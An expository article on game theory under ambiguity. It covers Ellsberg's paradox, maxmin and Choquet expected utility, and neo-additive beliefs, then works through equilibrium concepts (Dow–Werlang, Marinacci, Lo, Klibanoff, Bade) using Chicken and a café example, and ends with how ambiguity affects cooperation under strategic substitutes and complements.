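# Games Between Ambiguity-Averse Players: Equilibrium and Cooperation

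## Ambiguity and how it enters a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result depends partly on what other people choose. Its standard methods assume that every player can assign a probability to each thing the others might do. Often a player has no basis for doing so. For example, a firm facing a new rival has no record of that rival's behaviour, and a government in a new kind of crisis has no earlier cases to draw on. Economists call this ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risks with measurable odds from uncertainties without them. Strategic ambiguity is ambiguity about what the other players will do.

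Since the 1990s, economists have reworked parts of game theory for players who face strategic ambiguity and dislike it. In this work, cooperation means changing one's own action in a way that benefits the others. The main result is that pessimism about other players tends to raise cooperation in games where a player wants to do less of something when others do more of it, and to lower cooperation in games where a player wants to do more. The tools come from the theory of individual choice, where work on ambiguity began about thirty years earlier.

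### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, gave the word "ambiguity" its present technical meaning and illustrated it with two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in a proportion the bettor does not know. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. The bettor wins $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is the colour they bet on, and nothing otherwise. Most of the people Ellsberg questioned did not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they preferred Urn II to Urn I whether they were betting on red or black.

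Suppose such a person assigns the probability p to drawing red from Urn I. Preferring Urn II for the red bet means that p is below 1/2, but preferring it for the black bet means that 1 − p is below 1/2, so p is above 1/2. No number satisfies both conditions. Risk aversion, the dislike of gambles whose odds are known, cannot explain the pattern either. All four bets carry the same two prizes, so however strongly the person feels about winning or losing $100, only a difference in the chance of winning could make one bet better than another.

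Ellsberg's other example uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People usually prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but they also usually prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. The first preference requires P(red) > P(black). The second requires P(red) + P(yellow) < P(black) + P(yellow), so P(red) < P(black), which contradicts the first. The statistician Leonard Savage had proposed axioms under which a person's bets always reveal a consistent set of probabilities. Under one of them, the sure-thing principle, a choice between two bets should not depend on cases in which both pay the same. In each pair here, both bets pay the same on yellow, yet changing that payment reverses the usual choice.

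Ellsberg gathered his answers "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", but he reported that many people, including Savage, stood by their choices after being shown the conflict. Later controlled experiments supported his findings. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reviews studies that found the same tendency in students, business owners, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives. But a minority prefer the unknown urn, and many people who otherwise avoid ambiguity seem to welcome it when their chance of winning is small, since the true chance might be much better than it looks. The aversion also shrinks considerably when people price each bet separately instead of comparing two side by side.

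Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, used a coin toss to argue that the usual choices are unreasonable. Suppose a fair coin decides between the two bets people like in the single-urn example, red and black-or-yellow. Exactly one of those bets wins whichever ball is drawn, so the toss gives an even chance of $100. A coin toss between the two disliked bets, black and red-or-yellow, gives the same even chance. Raiffa argued that someone who prefers each liked bet to its rival should prefer the first toss, yet the two tosses are the same gamble. The usual reply is that mixing can act as a hedge. Each disliked bet is ambiguous by itself, but the ambiguity of one cancels that of the other, so the mixture may be worth more than either bet.

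### Sets of probabilities and capacities

Hedging is at the centre of the first formal model, maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, set out in a working paper and published in 1989. A person who has too little information to settle on one probability distribution keeps a whole set of them, C, and judges each action f by its lowest expected utility over that set:

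V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)]

Here u is the person's utility and E_p is the average under the distribution p. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that people choose this way exactly when their preferences meet five conditions. Three are the ordinary requirements of order, continuity and preferring what is better in every case. The fourth, uncertainty aversion, requires a mixture of two equally good actions to be at least as good as either. The fifth is a weaker form of the usual independence rule. It requires only that mixing two actions with the same sure thing leave their ranking unchanged, since a sure thing provides no hedge.

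The second model keeps a single measure of belief but drops the rule that probabilities add up. *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (Schmeidler, 1989) laid its foundation. The measure, called a capacity and written ν, only has to assign 0 to the impossible event, 1 to the certain event, and at least as much to any event as to a smaller event inside it. In the single-urn example, a person might set ν(black) = ν(yellow) = 1/6 and ν(black or yellow) = 2/3. The remaining 1/3 is belief that the person holds in "black or yellow" but cannot divide between the two colours.

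Averaging with a capacity takes some care. Multiplying each payoff by the capacity of its event can give absurd results: Machina and Siniscalchi describe a capacity of 1/2 on each of three colours, under which payoffs of 7, 8 and 9 would come to 12, more than a sure 10. Choquet expected utility avoids this by ranking the payoffs from best to worst, x₁ > x₂ > … > xₙ, on events E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ. The best payoff gets the weight ν(E₁). Each later payoff xᵢ gets the amount by which the capacity grows when its event joins the better ones:

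ν(E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eᵢ) − ν(E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eᵢ₋₁)

These weights sum to one. For a bet with utility 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the result is the capacity of the winning event.

The table applies both models to the single urn, with numbers from Machina and Siniscalchi. The maxmin column allows every division of the 60 balls. The Choquet column uses the capacity just described, with ν(red) = 1/3 and ν(red or black) = ν(red or yellow) = 1/2.

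| Bet wins on | Possible chance of winning | Maxmin value | Choquet value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Both columns reproduce the usual choices, and the two models are the same when the capacity is convex. A capacity ν is convex if ν(A ∪ B) + ν(A ∩ B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B) for all events A and B, which means roughly that belief grows faster as events combine. Its core is the set of all ordinary probability distributions that give every event at least its capacity. Any distribution in the core puts at least as much probability on the better outcomes as the Choquet weights do, so its expected payoff cannot be lower than the Choquet value. Convexity ensures that the Choquet weights are also a distribution in the core. The Choquet value is therefore the lowest expected payoff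 over the core, which is what maxmin computes. In the table's example, every distribution in the core gives red a probability of 1/3, while the probability of black ranges from 1/6 to 1/2. The lowest chance of winning on black is therefore 1/6, as in the last column.

Outside this class, the models differ. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that some sets of probabilities are not the core of any convex capacity. Non-convex capacities can describe people who are drawn to ambiguity, whom maxmin cannot describe.

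### Worst case, best case and best estimate

A general capacity is awkward to use, since it needs a separate number for nearly every combination of events. Most applications to games rely on a much simpler kind, the neo-additive capacity, which Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant (2003), in *Choice under Uncertainty with the Best and Worst in Mind*, introduced. It starts from an ordinary probability estimate π and two weights, γ and λ, neither negative and together at most one. Every event A that is neither impossible nor certain gets

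ν(A) = λ + (1 − γ − λ)π(A)

Under the Choquet rule the constant λ goes entirely to the best payoff and cancels out of all the payoffs in between, while the shortfall γ falls on the worst. The result is

value = γ × worst payoff + λ × best payoff + (1 − γ − λ) × expected payoff

Suppose π(red) = 1/2, γ = 0.3 and λ = 0.1 for the unknown urn, with payoffs in dollars. A bet on either colour is worth 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 40. The same bet on the known urn, where the person has full confidence in the odds, is worth 50. Setting γ = λ = 0 gives ordinary expected utility, and when γ = 1 the person considers only the worst outcome. When λ = 0, the capacity is convex and the rule is also a maxmin rule. The person then in effect allows that a share γ of the estimated probability might be misplaced, and assigns that share to the worst outcome.

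The formula is too simple to produce the usual choices in the single-urn example, where every bet has the same best and worst payoff. Ellsberg's own proposed rule could produce them, because it averaged the best estimate with the lowest expected payoff over the distributions a person still finds reasonable, and those never include an urn without red balls. A neo-additive player does not exclude unreasonable distributions, so in a game the worst payoff is the worst over everything the opponent could do, including moves that would make no sense for the opponent.

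The two weights also separate how much ambiguity a person perceives from how the person reacts to it. In *Ambiguity and Social Interaction*, Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2007) measure perceived ambiguity by the sum γ + λ, which is higher when the person has less confidence in π. They measure the person's attitude to ambiguity by γ/(γ + λ), the share of that sum placed on the worst case. Someone with γ = 0.4 and λ = 0.1 perceives as much ambiguity as someone with γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.4 but responds to it far more pessimistically. Both quantities are distinct from risk aversion, which is reflected in the utility numbers. Eichberger and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people can be averse to risk and fond of ambiguity, or the reverse.

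The neo-additive model separates ambiguity from attitude more cleanly than most models do. Eichberger and Kelsey (2013), in *Optimism and Pessimism in Games*, point out that in several rival theories a person's choices do not reveal how much of their behaviour comes from ambiguity and how much from their attitude to it. Chateauneuf and colleagues show that even the neo-additive weights can be recovered from choices only if there are at least three distinct possibilities. Against an opponent with two strategies, different combinations of γ, λ and π can fit the same behaviour.

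### From bets to games

In a game the unknown urn is another person. Ellsberg already listed "the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent" among the things likely to appear ambiguous. Suppose that Ann and Ben own the only two cafés in a village and must each decide, without consulting the other, whether to open on Sunday. A payoff matrix records the utility of every combination, Ann's first:

| | Ben opens | Ben stays closed |
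|---|---|---|
| **Ann opens** | 0, 0 | 10, 4 |
| **Ann stays closed** | 4, 10 | 4, 4 |

A best response is a strategy that has the highest value for a player, given what the player believes about the others. Ann's best response is to open if she is sure that Ben will stay closed, and to stay closed if she is sure that he will open.

One strategy dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Neither of Ann's strategies dominates the other. If she could also open with an expensive band that drew no extra customers, opening without the band would dominate opening with it. Ambiguity never makes a neo-additive player choose a dominated strategy, because its worst, best and expected payoffs are all lower than those of the strategy that dominates it.

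A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. The game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, one where Ann opens and Ben stays closed and one where Ben opens and Ann stays closed. In a third, each opens with probability 0.6, which leaves both indifferent between opening and staying closed.

Now suppose Ann thinks Ben is equally likely to open or stay closed. Opening has an expected payoff of 5, and staying closed gives her 4, so she opens if she is fully confident in her estimate. With γ = 0.4 and λ = 0.1, opening is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, so she stays closed. Swapping the two weights leaves the amount of ambiguity unchanged but raises the value of opening to 6.5, so she opens.

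Nash equilibrium rules out such doubts by assuming that players hold exact and correct beliefs about each other. *Extensive Form Games with Uncertainty Averse Players* (Lo 1995) restates the standard definition, in which each player's belief is a single probability distribution over the opponents' strategies. As the game theorist Rothe explains the reasoning, a rational player who knows a rational opponent's payoffs and can anticipate her beliefs can work out what she will do, and so faces only risk. The theory of strategic ambiguity relaxes the assumption of exact, correct beliefs. It deals with ambiguity about what a player with known payoffs will do, not ambiguity about payoffs or types (private characteristics such as costs or motives), which determine what game the players are in.

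Relaxing the assumption matters even when a player's best estimate is right. Suppose Ann's estimate puts probability one on Ben staying closed, and he does stay closed, but she has little confidence in the estimate (γ = 0.7 and λ = 0). Opening is then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to her, so she stays closed too. If Ben reasons the same way about Ann, both cafés stay closed. Each owner has predicted the other correctly, yet each forgoes a payoff of 10. To count this outcome as an equilibrium, a theory has to distinguish the strategies a player believes the others will play from those the player merely cannot rule out.

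## What counts as an equilibrium when players' beliefs are ambiguous

In a Nash equilibrium, a player's belief about an opponent and the opponent's behaviour are both ordinary probability distributions over strategies, so a theorist can require them to be equal. A non-additive capacity cannot equal anyone's behaviour. In the café example, Ann's estimate puts all its probability on Ben staying closed, but with γ = 0.7 her capacity gives that event only 0.3 and gives "Ben opens" 0. These values add up to 0.3, while the probabilities of Ben opening and staying closed must add up to one. *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in normal form games* (Rothe, 2010) describes the usual solution, which is to require only that players' beliefs are not wrong, since non-additive beliefs cannot be correct.

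To make this precise, theorists kept one property of Nash equilibrium. When players randomise in a Nash equilibrium, every strategy they use with positive probability is a best response. Eichberger and Kelsey (1994), in *Non-additive beliefs and game theory*, carry this over to capacities. Write νᵢ for player i's belief about the other player, supp νᵢ for its support, and Rᵢ(νᵢ) for the set of i's best responses to it. Two beliefs form an equilibrium under ambiguity if

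supp ν₁ ⊆ R₂(ν₂) and supp ν₂ ⊆ R₁(ν₁)

In a two-player equilibrium, the support of each player's belief contains only strategies that are best responses for the other player, given that other player's own ambiguous belief. With more players, the support of each player's belief must consist of combinations of the other players' best responses.

The two closed cafés meet this condition. Ann's support contains only "Ben stays closed", and staying closed is Ben's best response to his own doubts about her. The outcome is an equilibrium whenever γ is at least 0.6, because opening is worth 10(1 − γ), which is then no more than the 4 from staying closed. "Ben opens" lies outside Ann's support but still lowers the value she puts on opening. Eichberger and Kelsey interpret such strategies as events that a player thinks unlikely but cannot rule out, perhaps because she doubts the opponent's rationality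 or her own understanding of the game. They also assume that players never randomise, so if a support contains two strategies, the player does not know which one the opponent will choose.

### Defining the support

The support of an ordinary probability distribution is the smallest set of strategies with probability one or, equivalently, the smallest set whose complement has probability zero. For a capacity, these two definitions can give different sets. If γ is positive and λ = 0, only the set of all strategies has capacity one, so the first definition does not distinguish what a player believes from what she merely cannot rule out.

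The founding paper of this literature, Dow and Werlang's *Nash equilibrium under knightian uncertainty* (1993, published in a journal in 1994), therefore used the second description. It treats two-player games and defines the support of a belief as a set of strategies whose complement has capacity zero, where removing any strategy from the set would give the complement positive capacity. Such a set always exists, but there may be more than one. *Ambiguous games* (Marinacci 2000) instead defines the support as the set of strategies that each have positive capacity on their own. This set is unique but can be empty. Lo's (1996) much wider definition includes every strategy that has positive probability under at least one of the distributions a player considers possible.

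Ellsberg's single urn illustrates the differences. Suppose an opponent has three strategies, A, B and C, and the player knows only that A has probability 1/3, like the red ball in the urn. Then ν(A) = 1/3, ν(B) = ν(C) = 0 and ν(B or C) = 2/3. The last column of the table is for a player who knows nothing, so every set of strategies except the full set has capacity zero.

| Definition | Support when only the probability of A is known | Support when nothing is known |
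|---|---|---|
| Dow and Werlang | {A, B} or {A, C} | any single strategy |
| Marinacci | {A} | empty |
| Lo | {A, B, C} | {A, B, C} |

Under Dow and Werlang's definition of support, any strategy can be the support of a completely ignorant player's beliefs. Under Marinacci's definition, the support of her beliefs is empty, and an equilibrium requires a nonempty support. Eichberger and Kelsey show that for convex capacities, Marinacci's support is always contained in Dow and Werlang's, and that the two are equal whenever Dow and Werlang's is unique.

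For neo-additive beliefs with λ = 0 and γ below 1, the two definitions always give the same support, which is the set of strategies to which the estimate π gives positive probability. This fails under optimism, because a positive λ gives every strategy a positive capacity, including those the player does not expect at all. Eichberger and Kelsey therefore define the support of a neo-additive belief by π alone. The examples below use that definition.

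The founding papers also differ in how they fix the amount of ambiguity. Dow and Werlang measured ambiguity about an event A by the shortfall 1 − ν(A) − ν(not A), which is zero for an ordinary probability. For a neo-additive belief with λ = 0, it equals γ for every event that is neither impossible nor certain. Dow and Werlang proved that an equilibrium exists at any level of this shortfall, but Coimbra-Lisboa points out in *Nash Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty* that their proof covers only the case where the level is the same for all such events. Marinacci let the shortfall vary across events, so a player can be surer about some of an opponent's options than about others. He made the function that assigns a shortfall to each event a parameter of the game and proved that an equilibrium exists for any such function.

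### Mutual swerving in Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. The payoffs here are the row driver's first:

| | Other swerves | Other drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Drive on** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In two of the Nash equilibria, one driver swerves and the other drives on. In the third, each swerves with probability 1/2. Mutual swerving is not a Nash equilibrium, since a driver who is sure the other will swerve gets 4 by driving on and 3 by swerving.

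Now suppose that each driver's estimate puts probability one on the other swerving, with λ = 0. The worst that can happen to either is that the other drives on. The two choices are worth

swerve: (1 − γ) × 3 + γ × 1 = 3 − 2γ

drive on: (1 − γ) × 4 + γ × 0 = 4 − 4γ

Swerving is at least as good once γ ≥ 1/2. Each driver then expects only "swerve" from the other, and "swerve" is a best response for both, so mutual swerving is an equilibrium under ambiguity. Like the café owners, both drivers predict each other correctly but do not trust the prediction enough to act on it.

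Above γ = 1/2, the only equilibrium is for both drivers to swerve. A driver who thinks the other will swerve with probability p values swerving at 1 + 2p(1 − γ) and driving on at 4p(1 − γ), and when γ is above 1/2, swerving is worth more for every p. Below 1/2, the two Nash equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other drives on remain. In a third equilibrium, both drivers are indifferent, with p = 1/(2(1 − γ)). This probability is 1/2 without ambiguity and rises to 2/3 at γ = 1/4, because a more doubtful driver has to think the other likelier to swerve before driving on is worth as much as swerving.

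Optimism does not change the condition for mutual swerving to be an equilibrium, because a driver who expects the other to swerve already expects the best case. But a driver who expects the other to drive on, and puts weight λ on the best case, values swerving at 1 + 2λ and driving on at 4λ. When λ ≥ 1/2, it is therefore an equilibrium for both to drive on and crash.

### Why an equilibrium exists

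Chicken has an equilibrium at every level of γ, and so does every other game with finitely many players and strategies. Eichberger and Kelsey proved this for what they call simple capacities, which are neo-additive beliefs with λ = 0 and γ below 1. The proof turns the ambiguous game into an ordinary one. Let u(s, t) be a player's payoff from strategy s when the others play t, and let m(s) be the worst payoff that s can bring. The player ranks strategies by

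(1 − γ) × expected value of u(s, t) + γ × m(s)

Dividing everything by 1 − γ leaves the ranking unchanged. The player therefore behaves exactly like an expected utility maximiser whose payoffs are

w(s, t) = u(s, t) + (γ / (1 − γ)) × m(s)

Giving every player payoffs of this form produces an ordinary finite game, which by Nash's theorem has an equilibrium, possibly one in which players randomise. We can use the probabilities in that equilibrium as the players' estimates π and attach each player's γ to them. Every strategy in a support is then a best response in this game, and therefore also a best response for the ambiguity-averse player in the original game, as the definition of equilibrium under ambiguity requires.

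In Chicken the worst payoffs are 1 for swerving and 0 for driving on. At γ = 0.6 the multiplier is 1.5, so the payoffs from swerving rise from 3 and 1 to 4.5 and 2.5. The payoffs from driving on stay at 4 and 0, so swerving now dominates. Pessimism about the other driver has exactly the same effect as a bonus for choosing the safer strategy, so nobody could tell the two apart from the drivers' choices alone.

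The same method handles neo-additive optimists if one also adds a multiple of each strategy's best payoff. More general forms of optimism are harder because the standard fixed-point arguments need preferences that favour mixtures, and optimists may dislike mixtures. Eichberger and Kelsey avoided this problem with a different technique that works for games with strategic complements. Dominiak and Eichberger (2016), in *Equilibrium under Ambiguity (EUA) for Belief Functions*, proved that equilibria exist in finite games with any number of players. Their result allows for optimism and covers belief functions, a broad class of capacities.

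Hartmann and Kelsey (2024), in *Location Invariance and Games with Ambiguity*, work directly with sets of probabilities. Their players average the lowest and the highest expected payoff over such a set. The amount of ambiguity has to be fixed before anyone knows which strategies the players will expect in equilibrium, so Hartmann and Kelsey need a way to tell when different sets contain the same ambiguity. They say that two sets do if one is a shifted copy of the other. Suppose two urns each hold 100 balls, all white or black. The first has at least 20 white and at least 40 black balls, and the second has at least 10 white and at least 50 black. The chance of drawing white lies between 0.2 and 0.6 in the first and between 0.1 and 0.5 in the second, but in both the colour of 40 balls is unknown. The shifted copies of a set correspond one to one with ordinary probability distributions, provided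 that at least one strategy has positive probability throughout the set. Choosing among the copies can therefore replace choosing among mixed strategies in Nash's proof, which gives an equilibrium for any fixed amount of ambiguity and any attitude to it.

### Between Nash equilibrium and maximin

A maximin player chooses the strategy whose worst payoff is highest. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s, built their theory on this rule. The rule leads to the same play as Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but not in most other games. Nash equilibrium became the standard tool.

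Eichberger and Kelsey show that equilibrium under ambiguity connects Nash equilibrium with maximin play. With λ = 0, every game has a threshold below 1 such that all players choose maximin strategies when γ exceeds it. If γ is close enough to zero, play in a two-player game matches some Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, where swerving is the maximin strategy, the switch to maximin play occurs at γ = 1/2.

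In other games a tiny doubt is enough. Rothe gives this one, with the row player's payoffs first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | −99, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The column player does better with Left whatever the row player does. A row player who is certain that the other will see this chooses Top. With the slightly doubtful belief in Left, however, Top is worth (1 − γ) × 1 + γ × (−99) = 1 − 100γ, so she chooses Bottom if γ exceeds 1/100. Bottom is not rationalizable, which means that no reasoning in which each player takes the other's rationality for granted can lead to it. Dow and Werlang had already found that cautious play of this kind can be an equilibrium in their theory. They concede that the players in their theory are not logically omniscient, meaning that the players do not draw every conclusion that follows from what they know. In the same paper, Dow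 and Werlang use the idea to explain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played twice.

With three or more players, Eichberger and Kelsey get Nash play at low γ only if all players believe that their opponents act independently and any two players hold the same beliefs about a third. Otherwise, Ann might suspect that two rival café owners are coordinating, or she and Ben might disagree about what a third owner will do. Nash equilibrium excludes both possibilities, while the definition of equilibrium under ambiguity allows them. A player's doubts about independent opponents also accumulate. If γ is 0.1 for each of seven opponents, her capacity for all seven doing what she expects is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48.

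### Definitions based on sets of probabilities

In 1996, Klibanoff and Lo both started from maxmin expected utility. Each player holds a set Q of probability distributions over the opponent's strategies and may randomise. The equilibrium in Klibanoff's *Uncertainty, Decision, and Normal Form Games* requires only that the opponent's actual strategy be in Q, and it includes both Nash equilibrium and maximin play as special cases.

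*Ambiguous Act Equilibria* (Bade, 2007) restates all these definitions for two players in terms of Q, so that they differ only in how closely beliefs must match behaviour. Every definition requires Q to contain the opponent's actual strategy. The table gives the further condition each definition adds and applies it to mutual swerving at γ = 0.6, where Q contains every distribution that gives swerving a probability of at least 0.4.

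| Equilibrium | Further condition on Q | Mutual swerving allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Klibanoff | none | yes |
| Dow and Werlang | no distribution in Q uses only some of the strategies that the opponent actually uses | yes |
| Marinacci | every distribution in Q gives positive probability to all the strategies that the opponent actually uses | yes |
| Lo | every strategy with positive probability under any distribution in Q is a best response for the opponent | no |

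Each condition is stricter than the one above it, and Nash equilibrium is stricter than all four. Lo's condition requires that a driver who fears the other might drive on must believe so only if driving on is a best response for the other. It rules out mutual swerving at γ = 0.6, because each driver has this fear but driving on is not a best response. Both drivers can have this fear in a Lo equilibrium only if they are both indifferent between swerving and driving on, as they are in the Nash equilibrium where they randomise.

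The same reasoning applies to all two-player games. If a player can fear only what the opponent would willingly do, some ordinary probability distribution over those strategies justifies the same choices. Bade finds that Lo's equilibria differ from Nash equilibria only when someone uses a strategy that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Eichberger and Kelsey conclude that the wide support is unsuitable for studying how ambiguity makes play differ from Nash equilibrium. Someone who thinks players should never fear irrational moves could see the same result as a reason to prefer Lo's approach.

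Theories also differ on whether players can hedge by randomising. Klibanoff's players can value a coin toss between two strategies as a hedge, much as in the reply to Raiffa's argument about Ellsberg's urns. In Eichberger and Kelsey's theory, players choose only pure strategies, so they cannot hedge this way. Rothe analyses games with and without the hedge, and regards the choice between them as an empirical matter.

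### Ambiguous randomising

Another way to make players' beliefs match behaviour is to let the behaviour itself be ambiguous. Bade imagines a professor who chooses between two exam topics based on how many leaves her basil plant has grown. Her students can know this rule exactly and still be unable to assign a probability to either topic. With strategies like this, the usual definition of Nash equilibrium applies unchanged, because players can know each other's strategies and still face ambiguity.

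Bade proves that if two players are both averse to ambiguity and satisfy some standard conditions, the combinations of actions that can occur in equilibrium are the same as in ordinary Nash equilibria with randomising. This can change when there is a third player. In a game that Bade adapts from Robert Aumann, players 1 and 2 each get 3 if they both stick to an agreed pair of actions. Player 3 chooses Left or Right and is indifferent between them as long as the other two stick to the agreement. Player 1 would get 8 by deviating if player 3 chose Right, and player 2 would get 8 by deviating if player 3 chose Left. Otherwise, the player who deviated would get nothing.

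Suppose players 1 and 2 both knew the probability p of Left. Player 1 would keep to the agreement only if 8(1 − p) ≤ 3, which means p is at least 5/8. Player 2 would keep to it only if 8p ≤ 3, which means p is at most 3/8. No probability satisfies both conditions. Now suppose player 3 uses an ambiguous device, and players 1 and 2 know only that p lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Each evaluates deviating at the value of p that makes it least attractive, which is 3/4 for player 1 and 1/4 for player 2. Deviating is then worth 8 × 1/4 = 2 to either of them, which is less than 3, so the agreement holds.

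Riedel and Sass published a similar theory in 2014, in which players can commit themselves to a device such as an urn with partly known contents. According to Eichberger and Kelsey, Riedel and Sass show by example that the theory can reproduce some behaviour seen in laboratories. In both theories the ambiguity comes from a device that a player has chosen to use, whereas in Chicken it comes from the other driver's doubts and no driver has to create it.

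### Objections to the concept

A common complaint is that equilibrium under ambiguity allows too many outcomes. In Chicken, each of the four outcomes is an equilibrium for some combination of γ and λ. In *Oligopolistic competition under knightian uncertainty*, Boff and Werlang model firms that compete by choosing how much to produce, and get the whole range of outcomes from monopoly to no production by varying only the firms' aversion to uncertainty. Hartmann and Kelsey build a game with three strategies for each player in which all nine combinations can be equilibria, and admit that "a theory that can model almost everything is not very convincing".

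They suggest narrowing the theory, for example by assuming that all players have the same attitude to ambiguity or that they are purely pessimistic. With λ = 0, a crash in Chicken cannot be an equilibrium, because a driver who expects the other to drive on gets 1 from swerving and 0 from driving on. For γ above 1/2, the theory then makes a single prediction, whereas Nash equilibrium does not.

Ambiguity can also remove implausible Nash equilibria. Eichberger and Kelsey give an example in which one strategy pays 1 or 0, depending on the opponent, and another pays −1 or 0. Both players using the second strategy is a Nash equilibrium, since each gets 0 and neither can do better by switching alone. Any positive γ eliminates it, because the second strategy then has a negative value and the first does not. Ambiguity has this effect only if the two strategies have different worst payoffs. The complaint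 is therefore serious when a researcher picks γ and λ after seeing how people played, and much weaker when the weights come from another source.

The theory does not derive the weight γ from the game, and Bade objects that in Klibanoff's and Dow and Werlang's definitions nothing limits the weight that players put on actions the opponent never takes. Sustaining an outcome may require two players to hold very different views of the same event. She prefers Marinacci's approach, which fixes the amount of ambiguity in advance. Eichberger and Kelsey argue that a theory of games should take a player's attitude to ambiguity as given, because it is a personal characteristic. Economists treat risk aversion the same way. The argument is convincing for the attitude, γ/(γ + λ), but less so for the amount of ambiguity, γ + λ, which ought to depend on how well the players know each other and the game.

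Rothe interprets γ as the probability that the opponent is not rational. A player has an ordinary, correct belief about what a rational opponent would do, but is completely ignorant about what an irrational one would do and so assumes the worst. For a pure strategy, the resulting formula is the same as the neo-additive one with λ = 0. The belief about the rational opponent is an ordinary probability, so no definition of support is necessary. It is still unclear how a player would arrive at a value for γ.

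The most basic objection is that the players' beliefs are wrong. In the swerving equilibrium, both drivers give weight to the other driving on, which never happens. Bade shows that ordinary expected utility maximisers who disagree about what might happen can reproduce any two-player equilibrium of Klibanoff's kind, and therefore any of Dow and Werlang's or Marinacci's. In Chicken, for example, a driver who faces no ambiguity and thinks the other will drive on with probability γ values swerving at 3 − 2γ and driving on at 4 − 4γ, exactly as before. Bade concludes that these theories depart from Nash equilibrium mainly because they allow such disagreement, and that ambiguity aversion contributes rather little.

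Ambiguity aversion does contribute something, as Bade acknowledges, because an ambiguity-averse player makes mistakes in only one direction. If drivers could hold any mistaken belief, both might drive on, each sure that the other would swerve. Pessimistic drivers never do this if the supports of their beliefs meet the equilibrium condition. Their doubts also differ from a false forecast because each driver's best estimate is right.

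How much error is tolerable depends on how familiar the situation is. Bade expects a novice gardener to be unsure of the odds that her plants will grow and an experienced one to know them, and she suggests that professional goalkeepers know the odds of a penalty going left or right. Drivers who meet once have no past encounters to correct their doubts, but a γ of 1/2 is harder to defend for drivers who meet every day. Self-confirming equilibrium also allows lasting mistakes, but only about things players do not observe, and these drivers see each other swerve every time.

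## Why ambiguity raises cooperation with strategic substitutes and lowers it with strategic complements

In Chicken and the café game, pessimism moves both players towards the action that benefits the other player. In other games it does the opposite. For example, two people who each doubt that the other will work hard on a shared project may both work less and end up worse off. The effect depends on how one player's action changes what the other wants to do.

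### Externalities, substitutes and complements

Two players each choose a number, such as a donation, a price or a quantity of weapons. A player who chooses s receives the payoff u(s, t) when the other player chooses t. The game has a positive externality if a higher t raises u, as with donations to a shared cause, and a negative externality if a higher t lowers u, as with pollution.

An externality affects a player's payoff, but the player's choice of action s depends on its marginal benefit ∂u/∂s, the extra payoff from raising s slightly. Actions are strategic complements if this marginal benefit rises when t rises, and strategic substitutes if it falls. The cross-partial derivative ∂²u/∂s∂t is therefore positive for complements and negative for substitutes.

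When players have only two options, a comparison of payoffs replaces the derivative. In Chicken, swerving lowers a driver's payoff by 1 if she expects the other driver to swerve and raises it by 1 if she expects him to drive on. Swerving is a strategic substitute because it is less attractive when the other driver swerves too. It also has a positive externality because it always helps the other driver.

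### The theorem and why it holds

Eichberger and Kelsey (2002), in *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity*, worked out how ambiguity changes equilibrium in both kinds of game. Their games are symmetric, so all players have the same options and payoff function. Externalities are aggregate, so a player cares only about one overall measure of what the others do, as a team member might care only about the total work done by the rest of the team. Payoffs are concave in a player's own action, so each further increase in the action adds less to the payoff than the one before.

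Under these assumptions, if the externality is positive, more ambiguity raises the players' actions in a symmetric equilibrium when those actions are substitutes and lowers them when they are complements. Both effects reverse if the externality is negative.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with two players, neo-additive beliefs and no optimism (λ = 0). Let t be the action a player expects from the other, and let w be the most harmful action the other could take. With a positive externality w is the lowest possible action, and with a negative externality it is the highest. The player values the action s at

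(1 − γ) × u(s, t) + γ × u(s, w)

Write uₛ for the marginal benefit ∂u/∂s. For the doubtful player, the marginal benefit of raising s is

(1 − γ) × uₛ(s, t) + γ × uₛ(s, w)

A player with no doubts would have a marginal benefit of uₛ(s, t), so pessimism changes it by

γ × [uₛ(s, w) − uₛ(s, t)]

With a positive externality, w is lower than t. If actions are substitutes, the marginal benefit is higher when the other player does less, so the bracket is positive and the player does more. For example, a donor who fears that others will give little sees more need for her own gift. If actions are complements, the bracket is negative and the player does less, as when a worker who fears that his partner will do little sees less point in his own effort. With a negative externality, w is higher than t, which reverses both signs.

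In a symmetric equilibrium, both players choose the same action and the marginal benefit is zero. With substitutes, the marginal benefit falls steadily as both actions rise together, so there is only one such equilibrium, and a higher marginal benefit raises the equilibrium action. With complements, there may be several equilibria, and the claim is that the highest and lowest both fall.

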